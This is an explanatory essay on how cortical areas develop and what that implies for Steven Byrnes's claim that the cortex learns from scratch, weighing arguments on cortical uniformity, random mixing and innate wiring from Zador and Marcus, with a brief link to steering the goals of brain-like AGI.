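# What the development of cortical areas implies for brain-like AGI that learns from scratch

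## Cortical areas, brain-like AGI and learning from scratch

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it contains about 16 billion neurons, according to the review *Development and Arealization of the Cerebral Cortex* (Cadwell, Bhaduri and colleagues, 2019). Language, perception and planning depend on the cortex. Most of the human cortex is isocortex (also called neocortex), which has six layers of cells parallel to the surface. The rest, the allocortex, has fewer layers and includes the cortex for smell and the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

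A cortical area is a patch of this sheet with its own cell make-up, connections and function. The borders between areas can be sharp. At the edge of the primary visual area (V1), which handles signals from the eyes, the single fourth layer of the neighbouring area splits into three. In the primary motor area, which controls movement, the fourth layer is hard to see, but researchers have found neurons there with the connections typical of layer 4. The same basic cell types also recur across areas that look quite different under the microscope.

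Signals from the senses mostly reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The thalamus consists of separate clusters of neurons, and each cluster sends fibres to particular areas. For example, one passes signals from the eyes to V1, and another passes signals from the ears to the auditory area. The cortex also sends fibres back to the thalamus. "Thalamic input" refers to both the fibres running from the thalamus to the cortex and the signals they carry.

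### How the sheet becomes divided

None of these areas is visible in the early embryo. The sheet is divided into areas by a process biologists call arealization, and their research on it has centered on two hypotheses since the late 1980s.

Rakic (1988), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Determinants of Neocortical Parcellation*, set out the protomap hypothesis, which holds that the cells that produce cortical neurons already carry a map of the future areas. These parent cells line the fluid-filled cavities inside the embryonic brain. Rakic described the lining as a mosaic of small units, each producing about a hundred related neurons. The neurons travel outwards one after another along a shared guide fibre and stack into a column. Neighbouring units therefore produce neighbouring columns, which reproduces the lining's map in the cortex. Rakic suggested that regulatory genes, similar to those that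 divide a fruit fly's body into segments, assign the units to areas. An area's size then depends on how many units it has. He also allowed for outside influence, since his experiments indicated that a loss of input at a critical stage could change an area's final number of units.

A year later, O'Leary set out the protocortex hypothesis in *Do cortical areas emerge from a protocortex?* (1989). He argued that the parent cells generate a fairly uniform sheet, and that many features of the adult areas emerge long after the neurons have formed, under influences that vary across the sheet. He thought the main influence was probably incoming thalamic fibres. In newborn rats, for example, neurons in the fifth layer of the entire neocortex send long fibres towards the spinal cord. Those in the visual area later lose these fibres, while those in the areas for touch and movement keep them, so the adult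 pattern arises by pruning. But O'Leary expected some regional differences to date from the time when the neurons form, and he pointed out that changing an area's fate in an experiment shows only that the fate was not irreversibly fixed.

Later summaries tend to drop these hedges. For instance, a diagram in Huffman (2012), *The Developing, Aging Neocortex*, presents the protocortex model as a blank slate, a stronger claim than O'Leary made. Huffman herself concludes from work on mice blinded at birth that gene expression within the cortex and sensory input interact to form the map. Developmental biologists now generally accept some mixture of the two. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori (2003), in *Generating the Cerebral Cortical Area Map*, concluded that the cortex and the thalamus each acquire a first pattern independently and then shape each other. Cadwell and colleagues propose that genes and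 local chemical signals mark out broad "proto-regions", which neural activity gradually refines into areas with sharp borders.

It is harder to say how much each side contributes, partly because thalamic fibres arrive so early. In mice the first ones reach the underside of the cortex around embryonic day 14, midway through the period when cortical neurons form. In humans they are present in the developing cortical wall before the first cortical neurons appear, so there is no clear earlier stage at which to observe the cortex without them.

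### Brain-like AGI and the two subsystems

Some AI safety researchers care what the cortex starts with for a different reason. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do any intelligent work people can do, including long projects without human help. Brain-like AGI would learn and make decisions using principles similar to those of the human brain. It is a possible design, different from the large language models that are the leading AI systems of 2026.

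Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has developed the main account of what brain-like AGI would be like and why it could be dangerous. He published it as a series of posts in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. His announcement of the revision, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. Such a system builds a model of the world, plans with it, and learns from a reward signal which outcomes to pursue.

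Byrnes divides the brain into two parts according to whether they learn from scratch, a term defined precisely below. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, he estimates that over 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He later named this portion the Learning Subsystem. It includes the whole cortex, along with the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, and the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex that he defines broadly to include the nucleus accumbens. Together the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, adds about 10%.

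Everything else belongs to the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, along with smaller structures such as the habenula and parts of the pallidum. The thalamus doesn't fit neatly into either subsystem. Byrnes does not count it as fully learning from scratch, but he thinks one of its main functions is to serve as part of the cortex's learning machinery.

The third post, *Two subsystems*, explains the word "steering". The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specific circuits that evolution has shaped, and some act without the cortex. For a mouse, a dark shape expanding in the upper part of the visual field often means a diving bird, and the mouse's brainstem has a detector for such shapes that connects directly to a circuit for running away. Other circuits send reward and error signals to the Learning Subsystem. On this account, the cortexes of squirrels and humans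 run roughly similar learning algorithms but end up doing very different things, largely because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards, say, social standing.

Chen and Macosko, two neuroscientists at the Broad Institute, have since adopted the same division in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026). They start from recent atlases of the cell types in the mouse brain. Neurons are most varied in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, whereas the cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat largely the same types many times. This fits the idea that evolution put most of its detailed instructions into the Steering Subsystem. It is weaker evidence about what the cortex can do before it learns, because neurons of the same type can still have very different connections.

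### What learning from scratch means

Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its output signals at first benefit the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime.

Byrnes's standard example of learning from scratch is an artificial neural network. It consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. Engineers usually set the weights at random before training, so a network meant to label photographs labels them arbitrarily at first. Training then adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples, and over many rounds the labels become accurate. Byrnes proposes that the cortex begins in the same condition or an equivalent one. He counts an empty memory as equivalent, since a new flash drive holds nothing useful until somebody writes to it.

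The "lifetime" in the definition begins before birth. Learning could start in the womb, where the developing nervous system generates its own patterned firing, called spontaneous activity. Cadwell and colleagues date the onset of this activity in the human cortex to about 18 weeks after conception. Evidence that a newborn's cortex can already do something sophisticated would therefore not be enough to refute the hypothesis.

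A network that starts with random weights already has a learning algorithm and a layout of connections, which make some patterns far easier for it to learn than others. Learning from scratch is therefore different from the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. Byrnes says that even a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 different parts would count as learning from scratch. He accepts cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all parts of the cortex run more or less the same algorithm, but the cortex could learn from scratch even if that hypothesis were false.

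The hypothesis also doesn't imply that nurture matters more than nature. On Byrnes's account, the brainstem and hypothalamus supply plenty of innate behaviour, and what the Learning Subsystem learns need not come from the outside world. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird tries out sounds, its brainstem scores them, and a learning algorithm gradually adjusts the sounds to score higher. Every bird of the species might end up with the same song, which most people would rightly call innate even though each bird had to learn it.

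Evidence that the cortex is plastic does not show that it learns from scratch, because plasticity is a much broader notion. Neuroscientists use the word for any lasting change in the brain that particular conditions trigger, including changes in parts that do not learn from scratch. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive after it has won several fights. Byrnes compares this circuit to a counter in a computer program, because the genes specify the whole behaviour and leave one number to be filled in. A learning algorithm of the kind he means may adjust millions of values, none of which has a meaning beforehand. He grants that there could be cases in between, but says the real examples he has met fall clearly on one side or the other.

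### Where innate information can sit

These distinctions become easier to apply once the possible locations of innate information are separate. There are four.

| Location | In an artificial network | In the cortex | Does learning from scratch allow useful innate information there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | The procedure that adjusts the weights | The rules by which activity strengthens or weakens connections | Yes |
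| Architecture | Which layers feed into which | Which areas connect to each other and to which parts of the thalamus | Yes |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the learning rate or the size of a layer | How fast an area learns, or when its period of greatest sensitivity begins and ends | Yes |
| Initial weights | Connection strengths before training | Strengths of individual connections before any learning | No |

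Byrnes also lists the inference algorithm, the innate rules that turn stored information into an output at a given moment. It can be grouped with the learning rule, since both are part of the program rather than something the program has learned.

An innate prior is any genetically specified bias towards certain patterns or behaviours, wherever in the system it is stored. Both sides accept that the brain has many, but they disagree about the bottom row of the table. On the rival view, which Byrnes associates with evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and with people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", genes put usable structure into the cortex itself. In the pretraining version, the cortex resembles a network that has been trained on one task before being given another. It still learns a great deal, but it can do something useful from the start.

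Architecture and initial weights can overlap. Architecture in Byrnes's sense is a large-scale wiring plan, but a plan that specified every connection between individual neurons would amount to a list of weights, because a missing connection is the same as a weight of zero. Whether innate wiring counts as architecture or initial weights therefore depends on how finely the genes specify it. A genome holds far less information than a full list of the brain's connections would need, a constraint called the genomic bottleneck.

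### What arealization could settle

Whether the cortex begins as a protomap or a protocortex is only loosely related to whether it learns from scratch. A protomap could consist entirely of architecture and hyperparameters: genes might fix where V1 lies, how many neurons it has and which thalamic fibres it attracts, but V1 might still be unable to use any input from the eyes until it has learned. Conversely, a perfectly uniform early sheet could contain the same ready-made, useful circuit in every part. Findings about arealization bear on learning from scratch only if they show what the genes specify within an area, and whether that is enough to produce useful output before learning.

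The answer could affect how far people can control what a brain-like AGI wants. Byrnes starts with the example of a mouse escaping a diving bird. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, nothing determines in advance which of its neurons will come to respond to expanding dark shapes, or whether any will, so the genome cannot attach the escape circuit to them. The mouse therefore needs a second detector in the brainstem. A programmer who wanted an AGI to care about curing Alzheimer's disease would have the same problem. The concept would sit somewhere in a vast body of learned, unlabelled data, and it would not exist early in training, so the programmer could not simply write code that refers to it. The programmer could write the reward function, but Byrnes regards choosing a safe one as an unsolved problem.

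If genes do place usable content at predictable locations in the cortex, evolution may have a more direct way of tying drives to what the cortex represents, and a designer might be able to copy it. How much control this would give depends on the kind of content. For example, being able to build in a bias towards face-like patterns would still leave a designer far from being able to build in a concept of honesty.

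## The case that the cortex is a general learner

The view that the whole cortex does one kind of job goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In 1957 he discovered that the cortex consists of vertical columns of cooperating nerve cells, with each column processing its own information (National Academy of Sciences memoir, 2024). In a 1978 essay in Edelman and Mountcastle's *The Mindful Brain*, he proposed that these columns process their input in much the same way throughout the neocortex. He wrote that there was "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*). In his view, a motor area is motor because of what it connects to. If he was right, working out the local circuit in one area would reveal a good deal about all the others.

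The computer engineer Jeff Hawkins brought the proposal to a wide audience in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. Hawkins argued that the areas look so alike that trained anatomists can't agree on the differences, and that even those differences come from what each area is connected to. In his account, genes specify the connections, and the tissue runs a "common algorithm" everywhere. Information Philosopher points out that this term is Hawkins's, since Mountcastle had written only of "qualitatively similar" processing. Mountcastle's later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), is more cautious still, and allows that the units may differ between large divisions of the cortex in cell types, wiring and even mode of processing.

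Anatomists have since confirmed much of the resemblance, but the evidence for the column itself is weaker. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for columns in the visual cortex and found winding slabs instead of pillars. According to the history *The life of the cortical column*, they doubted whether the arrangement was strictly columnar because the cells' preferred angle changed so gradually across the surface. Many researchers now prefer to describe a "canonical microcircuit", a diagram of which kinds of cell connect to which, with no fixed boundaries. The original diagram came from V1 in cats, and *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) treats its extension to other species as an open question.

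Even so, the evidence for a repeated layout is fairly strong. *Neuronal circuits of the neocortex*, a 2004 review by Douglas and Martin, reported the same basic arrangement of excitatory neurons wherever anyone had looked. In *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), Granier, Wilmes and colleagues argue that a few blueprints of connections between cell types can describe most cortical wiring, and they take this as a hint of a single algorithm. They also note exceptions. For instance, gene activity varies greatly between areas in excitatory neurons, but not in inhibitory ones. Areas with the same wiring diagram can still have different connection strengths, so the shared diagram is better evidence about the algorithm than about what the cortex contains before it learns.

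### Universal learning machines

Jacob Cannell's LessWrong post *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) turned Mountcastle's idea into a theory of the whole mind. Cannell argued against "evolved modularity", the view of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the mind is a collection of specialised programs, each evolved to solve a particular problem such as recognising faces or choosing a mate.

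A universal learning machine, as Cannell defines it, starts with a prior, which makes some models of the world more likely than others before any data arrive; an initial utility function, which scores outcomes; and a general learning algorithm. Cannell admits that any innate skill could be built into the prior, but he expects the prior to be tiny compared with what the machine eventually learns. In the brain, he thinks, the innate part consists of the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits. The genome specifies whole modules, and learning sets the individual connections. The basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes much of the striatum, learn to route information between the cortical modules, a bit like a computer's central processor.

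Every human brain has the same areas in the same places doing the same jobs, which Cannell concedes seems to favour his opponents. Mountcastle's reasoning explains how a universal learner could also produce this layout. If the wiring delivers visual signals to the same patch of cortex in everyone, that patch will learn to process them in everyone.

Alex Zhu's *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020) collects the evidence for non-specialists, and much of it overlaps with Cannell's. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of young ferrets, that cortex became a working visual area. Some blind people learn to find their way by echoes, using cortex that would normally serve vision. One man lost the entire left half of his brain at the age of five and later finished college and held a steady job. These cases are hard to explain if each area can do only the job it evolved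 for. But they are weaker tests of a fully general learner than they seem. In the first two, one sense uses cortex that normally serves another, and perhaps only sensory areas are interchangeable. In the third, the man's right hemisphere had counterparts to most of the areas he lost.

Zhu also raises a rival explanation. Stem cells start out alike and become skin or muscle depending on their location. Cortical tissue might similarly have one genetic program that visual input switches on and another that sound switches on. The cortex would then look flexible without containing a general learner.

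Zhu used to think something like this was probably true, but gave it up because of deep learning, the training of large artificial networks on a great deal of data. A single general method had produced good image recognition, speech synthesis and Go. Go was the most surprising, because judging a board position seemed to involve a kind of strategy that recognising a cat does not. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero looked ahead at possible moves, but its network playing without lookahead still reached a rating of 3,055. That was not far below the 3,144 of the complete earlier program that had beaten the European champion 5–0. Zhu argued that if simple general learners can do so much, the simplest assumption is that the cortex is one.

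By 2026, AI has shown that general learning algorithms exist, which removes the old objection that no simple algorithm could learn such varied skills. *A Decade Later* (2025), a note from the company Cannell now runs, treats this progress as a vindication of his post. But the progress only shows what is possible, and the cortex might still have got its abilities another way. Zhu says the inference from AI to the cortex depends on how closely artificial networks resemble human intuition, and the experts Zhu cites disagree about that.

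Supporters of a common algorithm also don't know what the algorithm is. Zhu's candidate is predictive coding, in which higher levels of the cortex predict the signals arriving from lower levels, and the two streams correct each other. Zhu likes it because it might cover planning as well as perception, but was unsure how much physiological evidence supports it. Five years later, Granier and colleagues still found it unclear how local circuits process predictions, or whether those circuits calculate the difference between a prediction and the actual signal. They also caution against picturing the cortex as a neat stack of levels, citing an estimate that the mouse cortex scores 19% on a scale from 0% (a random arrangement) to 100% (a perfect hierarchy).

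### From uniformity to learning from scratch

In the January 2026 version of *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes uses uniformity, the idea that every part of the adult isocortex runs more or less the same algorithm, to argue for learning from scratch. Different parts of the isocortex process sights and sounds, control movement, produce language and make plans. If they all run more or less the same algorithm, something else must explain why they end up so different. Learning can explain it, because one learning algorithm will acquire quite different skills if it receives different inputs and error signals. For example, engineers have trained the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to produce text, images, music and commands for robots. Byrnes says he can't see how uniform tissue could do so many jobs without learning from scratch, so anyone who accepts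 uniformity should probably accept learning from scratch too.

The last step is the weakest, because uniformity concerns the algorithm, and two networks can run the same algorithm from different starting weights. If genes gave the visual area weights suited to edges and the auditory area weights suited to pitch, and one learning rule then improved both, the cortex would be uniform in Byrnes's sense but would not learn from scratch. Uniformity makes it likely that learning explains most of the difference between areas, but it doesn't rule out useful starting weights set by genes.

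Byrnes claims that a researcher who really understood one area of the isocortex would be well on the way to understanding any other part of the cortex. He knows that areas differ in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their neurons and their connections, but he treats these as differences in hyperparameters, architecture and error signals.

Byrnes's argument from gradation supports this reading. Allocortex can have as few as three layers and isocortex usually has six, but anatomists find intermediate types between them, and the change is fairly continuous. Byrnes argues that two unrelated algorithms could not blend like this. For example, a program that sorts lists can't be turned into one that solves logic puzzles through a series of small changes that each leave a useful program. But a learning algorithm can keep working while its settings change gradually. His example is the ResNet,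 an artificial network built from blocks that each add a correction to the signal passing through. An engineer could shrink the blocks little by little until they vanished, and the network would still learn at every stage.

Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, describe a similar gradient but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. V1, the source of the canonical diagram, is perhaps the most extreme area, with very dense cells and sharply distinct layers. Most areas have less distinct layers, and some lack a clear fourth layer. Beul and Hilgetag think it unlikely that the internal wiring stays the same while the layers change so much, and they point to reports that it does vary. Byrnes could answer that these areas share the same circuit with different settings. The gradient is consistent with that answer but doesn't establish it, because an intermediate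 area might also contain two different circuits in varying proportions. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports uniformity and isn't direct evidence about the initial weights.

Some theorists who like the idea of a common circuit apply it to only part of the cortex. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (2020) covers only sensory cortex, because there is evidence that frontal cortex computes different things. Within sensory cortex, the theory attributes a layer's extra thickness to extra processing. For example, the sixth layer is unusually thick in the parietal cortex, where there may be a lot of motor input to integrate. The theory has no similar explanation for why the extent to which neurons in a layer fluctuate together differs from region to region.

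In 2014 Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean listed ten computations that they thought the cortex performs in different ways. In *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020), Byrnes sketched how one algorithm could handle all ten. He later added a warning that he wrote the post early in his self-education in neuroscience, that it contains "mistakes and confusions", and that he keeps it online only for historical interest. He doesn't specify which answers were wrong, so we can't assume that he still holds any of them. He still accepts uniformity, but in the 2026 version he says that he won't argue for it in detail.

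### One algorithm or many

Byrnes doesn't need to take this further because his main claim, that the cortex learns from scratch, is weaker than uniformity and doesn't depend on it. Beul and Hilgetag's doubts, or proof that frontal cortex computes something special, would therefore count against the claim that the whole cortex runs one algorithm, but wouldn't refute his main claim. He would, however, lose the argument from uniformity and have to rely more on his other evidence.

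The weaker claim also has a difficulty that the strong one largely avoids. A commenter on the post pointed out that innate information in a learning rule can pass into the weights very quickly. In the extreme case, which nobody thinks describes the brain, the rule's first step could set every weight to its adult value. Such a cortex would arguably satisfy the definition of learning from scratch, even though its genes had specified everything. Learning from scratch therefore seems to be an interesting claim only if the learning rules are general enough for the results to depend heavily on the data. A single rule that serves vision, language and movement would have to be general, but 50,000 tailor-made rules might not be.

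The same commenter asked why evolution would not have prepared the visual cortex for edges in advance. Animals have seen edges for as long as they have had eyes, so genes that did this should have helped them. Byrnes replied with an argument that does not depend on uniformity.

### Random mixing

The argument concerns pattern separation, in which the brain combines a set of inputs in many different ways and spreads the results over a much larger number of cells. For example, suppose there are four input lines. Pattern A activates lines 1, 2 and 3, and pattern B activates lines 2, 3 and 4, so they share two of their three active lines. Suppose also that there are twenty cells, each of which receives input from a random three of the four lines and fires only when all three are active. About five cells will be connected to lines 1, 2 and 3 and fire only for A, and about five others will be connected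 to lines 2, 3 and 4 and fire only for B. The two patterns therefore activate entirely different cells, even though they overlap on the input lines.

Which cells fire for a given input depends on chance. Cell 7 might fire for A in one animal and for B in its identical twin, so a genetically specified connection from cell 7 wouldn't help a later neuron respond to A. The neuron has to learn which cells are active when A is present and strengthen its connections from them. Byrnes concludes that any circuit that reads the output of such a layer must learn from scratch, even if having its connections set in advance would benefit the animal.

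An engineer would usually train the first layer too, and so wouldn't need random mixing. The standard method is backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each earlier connection contributed to it. Real neurons can't run backpropagation in its usual form. Researchers have proposed many substitutes, but Byrnes is unsure whether the brain uses any of them. Training a single layer is much easier for neurons, so evolution may have produced a wide random layer followed by one that learns. If the cortex does use one of the substitutes, as the commenter thought plausible, this reason for random mixing would be much weaker. But Byrnes thinks pattern separation has other uses too, such as keeping activity sparse enough to prevent seizures.

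According to Byrnes, pattern separation happens in the cerebellum, part of the hippocampus, and the fourth layer of many, though not all, areas of the isocortex. The cerebellum's roughly 50 billion tiny granule cells make up more than half the neurons in the human brain. Fruit flies have a similar structure, the mushroom body. In each case, he claims only that the connections are random locally. The broad arrangement of inputs may be orderly, but chance determines which cell within a tiny cluster connects to which nearby input.

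Byrnes gives three reasons to think the wiring is random. First, random wiring would work well, because it statistically guarantees that different patterns activate mostly different cells. That makes it a sensible design, but doesn't show that the brain uses it. Second, the genome holds less than a gigabyte, or under one bit for each granule cell in the cerebellum, so it can't list their connections. A short rule could still produce orderly wiring, though. Third, genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the mushroom body. This is the most direct evidence of the three, but fruit flies have no cortex, and Byrnes says he isn't sure about vertebrates.

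The argument is most doubtful for layer 4 of the cortex, where the commenter raised three objections. Neighbouring cells there tend to respond to similar things, because sensory areas contain orderly maps. The connections from layer 4 to the layers above contact specific parts of the receiving neurons. And animals that have never opened their eyes already have visual neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this last finding would hold without the waves of spontaneous activity in the retina, and the commenter replied that blocking those waves badly disrupts the visual cortex. The neurons may therefore have learned their preferences before the eyes opened.

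The point about maps is harder to answer. Suppose all the input lines to one small patch carry roughly the same information, such as whether there is a vertical edge at one spot in the visual field. However randomly the patch mixes them, most of its cells will respond to that edge, and a later neuron could use their combined activity without learning anything. Local randomness would then stop genes from preparing distinctions finer than the patch, but not coarser ones. So the argument is considerably stronger for the cerebellum than for the cortex, and it doesn't rule out the kind of head start that uniformity also allows.

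### Explanatory success as evidence

Byrnes nevertheless says he is quite confident. He cites uniformity, random mixing and evidence that the brainstem controls most newborn behaviour. His biggest reason, though, is that he has tried for years to explain facts from neuroscience and psychology by assuming that the cortex learns from scratch, and he keeps finding explanations that strike him as elegant. The assumption rules out many explanations, so if it were false, he would expect to have got stuck quickly.

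This is a legitimate kind of evidence, and it would be strong if the assumption were as restrictive as he says. It does require Byrnes to explain, whenever the cortex does something useful, how it learned to do so and where the training signal came from, a question he thinks most neuroscientists neglect. But it also leaves him a lot of freedom, because he can assign an innate behaviour to the brainstem, suppose that learning took place in the womb, or appeal to an innate difference in wiring. He has also moved the boundary of the Learning Subsystem. The first version of the post put 96% of the brain inside it, and in 2024 he took out the thalamus and the pallidum and lowered the figure to "more than 90%". The correction was reasonable and didn't affect the cortex, but being able to move the boundary lets him accommodate some facts that would otherwise count against his theory.

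Byrnes is also the main judge of his own explanations, and he devised most of them after the facts were known. To judge how strongly their success supports the hypothesis, we would need to know how well someone equally determined could explain the same facts by assuming that the cortex has a genetic head start. Byrnes has found few neuroscientists who ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has endorsed the idea that the cortex does, and Byrnes names *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, as the closest published match to his view. Because so few people work on the question, the hypothesis has faced much less determined criticism than readers might assume from its explanatory record.

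## The case that genes build structure into the cortex

Most people who have argued that genes put useful structure into the cortex were responding to someone other than Byrnes. Some criticised AI researchers who train networks from random weights. Others criticised neuroscientists who look for one repeated circuit, or social scientists who treat the mind as a blank slate. Their arguments therefore support different conclusions, only some of which conflict with learning from scratch.

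### Zador's argument from behaviour

Many animals have almost no time to learn. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, points out that squirrels can leap between trees at only a few months old, colts walk a few hours after birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. He contrasts them with the artificial networks of the time. One system that answered questions about pictures trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second for nearly four months to collect as many.

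Many AI researchers concluded that children must rely on a powerful form of unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels. Zador doubts that even a very clever algorithm of this kind could teach a colt to walk as early as it does. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. In his view, animals start life with highly structured wiring, which also lets them learn the rest quickly.

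His most striking example is burrowing. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still grow up to dig like their biological parents, so they can't simply be copying the adults around them.

Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. The outer loop, evolution, runs over generations and uses the number of offspring as its reward. The inner loop, learning, runs within one lifetime. An artificial network that starts from random weights has to get from its training what an animal gets from both loops. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning". On this view, a network needs far more examples than a child because the child begins with the results of evolution.

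Learning can change individual connections, but evolution can change them only through the genome, which is too small to list them and has to encode wiring rules instead. Zador therefore distinguishes innate wiring from transfer learning, in which engineers start a network on a new task with most or all of the weights it learned on an old one. People who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" have something like transfer learning in mind. Zador thinks much less information than that passes from one generation to the next, and that this may be an advantage, because general wiring rules are likely to work for a wider range of tasks. He even suggests that a single cortical circuit, with perhaps only minor variations, supports most of what mammals do, so his view is compatible with cortical uniformity.

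### Innate behaviour without an innate cortex

Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might be very different from the brainstem when it comes to learning. If the brainstem produces an innate behaviour, we can't infer anything about the cortex from it.

This answers several of Zador's examples. Spiders have no cortex. Mice defend themselves against expanding shadows, but they detect these with the brainstem circuit that Byrnes uses as his own example. The brainstem also has circuits that control movement, which might be enough for a colt's first steps. The deer mice could resemble Byrnes's imaginary songbird. Their genes might make a certain shape of tunnel rewarding, and their cortex might learn to dig it. The burrow would then be innate even though the cortex had started out useless.

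Two other examples are harder to set aside. The first is place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot. They form a map the first time young rats explore an open space outside the nest, and Byrnes counts the hippocampus as cortex. But Zador himself says that only the tendency to form maps is innate. The cells learn a new map whenever the animal enters a new environment, as Byrnes would expect of a memory system that begins empty and fills quickly.

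The other example is faces. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them on first exposure. Adults have a cortical area that responds selectively to faces, and people with damage there have lasting trouble processing faces. Zador concludes that innate face circuitry provides a scaffold, to which each person adds the faces they know. However, the infant and monkey findings are about behaviour, while the finding about the cortex comes from adults. A brainstem circuit might direct a newborn's gaze towards faces and so give the cortex plenty of them to learn from. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex doesn't control an infant's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and only gradually begins to over the first year and beyond.

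Byrnes's reply weakens Zador's evidence but doesn't show that his conclusion is false. The brainstem might produce most newborn behaviour, and the cortex might still contain some useful circuits of its own. Zador's idea of innate wiring includes the strengths of connections as well as which neurons they join. If genes set useful strengths anywhere in the cortex, that part doesn't learn from scratch.

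### Different building blocks in different areas

In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) asked whether the search for a single cortical circuit was misguided. After nearly four decades, neuroscientists still disagreed about whether such a circuit existed. Marcus and colleagues proposed instead that the cortex contains many kinds of small circuits, each performing an elementary operation that many tasks can reuse. Sensory areas might be rich in circuits for recognising patterns, and motor areas in circuits for putting actions in order. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, might have circuits for holding information in mind and for variable binding, which means linking a role such as "subject of the sentence" to whatever currently fills it, such as "dog". A complex ability like language would combine many of these circuits.

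In a talk the same year, *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, the psychologist Gary Marcus explained the idea with an analogy from electronics. Some chips are grids of blocks that look alike, but an engineer can configure one block to add numbers and another to process a signal. As a graduate student, Marcus had expected to find a custom-built circuit in Broca's area, which is important for language, but he gave up that idea because the cortex looks too similar everywhere. He now compares cortical areas to a wing and an arm, which share a plan but differ in kind as well as in size. Such variations often evolve when a gene is duplicated and one copy then changes. Colour vision, for example, became possible when animals had two kinds of light receptor that responded to different wavelengths.

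A companion paper, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), suggests how genes could do this. The types of neuron and their positions might be much the same throughout the cortex, with genes guiding only the "last mile" of wiring. In one area, a neuron might carry a molecular tag that makes it connect to neighbours with a matching tag. A neuron of the same shape in another area might carry a different tag and adjust its connections in response to activity. Under a microscope, the two areas would look alike unless somebody traced the individual connections.

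Marcus used this idea to answer a study of touch cortex in rodents, which found that the types of cell present predict about 75% of the variation in how they connect. He noted that the remaining 25% leaves plenty of room for differences. The study also compared the same area in different animals, so it didn't show that different areas share the same wiring.

Direct evidence also shows differences between cortical areas. According to Marcus and colleagues, the dominant local connections in motor cortex run down from layer 2 to layer 5, while primary sensory areas have prominent connections up from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3. Neurons in frontal cortex are much more likely to connect back to one another. Neurons receive signals on small bumps called spines, and the main excitatory neurons in prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines as those in the primary visual areas. Most excitatory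 connections in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in frontal cortex strengthen, which may help neurons there keep firing after a stimulus has gone.

These findings rule out a cortex made of identical copies, a view hardly anybody holds. Byrnes would describe the differences as hyperparameters and architecture, and it isn't obvious how much settings have to differ before they amount to a different algorithm. The measurements alone also don't show whether genes or experience produced the differences. Marcus and his co-authors made a good case that areas could compute different things, but their case that this actually happens was much weaker. They called their list of computations a preliminary "guess", and Marcus told his audience that the conjecture wasn't yet testable.

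Their discussion of rewired ferrets is more useful. Cannell thinks these experiments, along with evidence such as echolocation in blind people, decisively refute the idea that cortical regions rely on complex innate circuits for specific tasks. Marcus and colleagues reply that the ferrets' auditory cortex kept some of its original properties and that the vision it provided had defects. Molecular cues shared by visual and auditory areas also helped guide the visual fibres, and such cues might not guide them into prefrontal cortex. Nobody seemed to have managed that, and Mriganka Sur, who led the experiments, told Marcus that his group hadn't tried very hard to reroute fibres elsewhere. Marcus infers that it's difficult, but if few people have tried, the lack of successes is only slight evidence of that.

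The 2014 paper also used the weakness of AI at the time as evidence. Deep learning worked well for recognising speech and images, but Marcus and colleagues observed that it had made little progress in reasoning or understanding language. Large language models have since made this argument outdated. Marcus could reply that they succeeded because engineers built the right operation into transformers, namely attention, which lets a network look up relevant items. The companion paper had already praised early networks with attention because they seemed to learn variable binding. But a transformer repeats the same kind of layer many times and learns nearly everything else, which looks more like a uniform cortex than one with many different innate circuits.

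Marcus and Zador also disagree about what makes humans special. Marcus doubts that having more of the same circuits could explain why humans have language and rats don't. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

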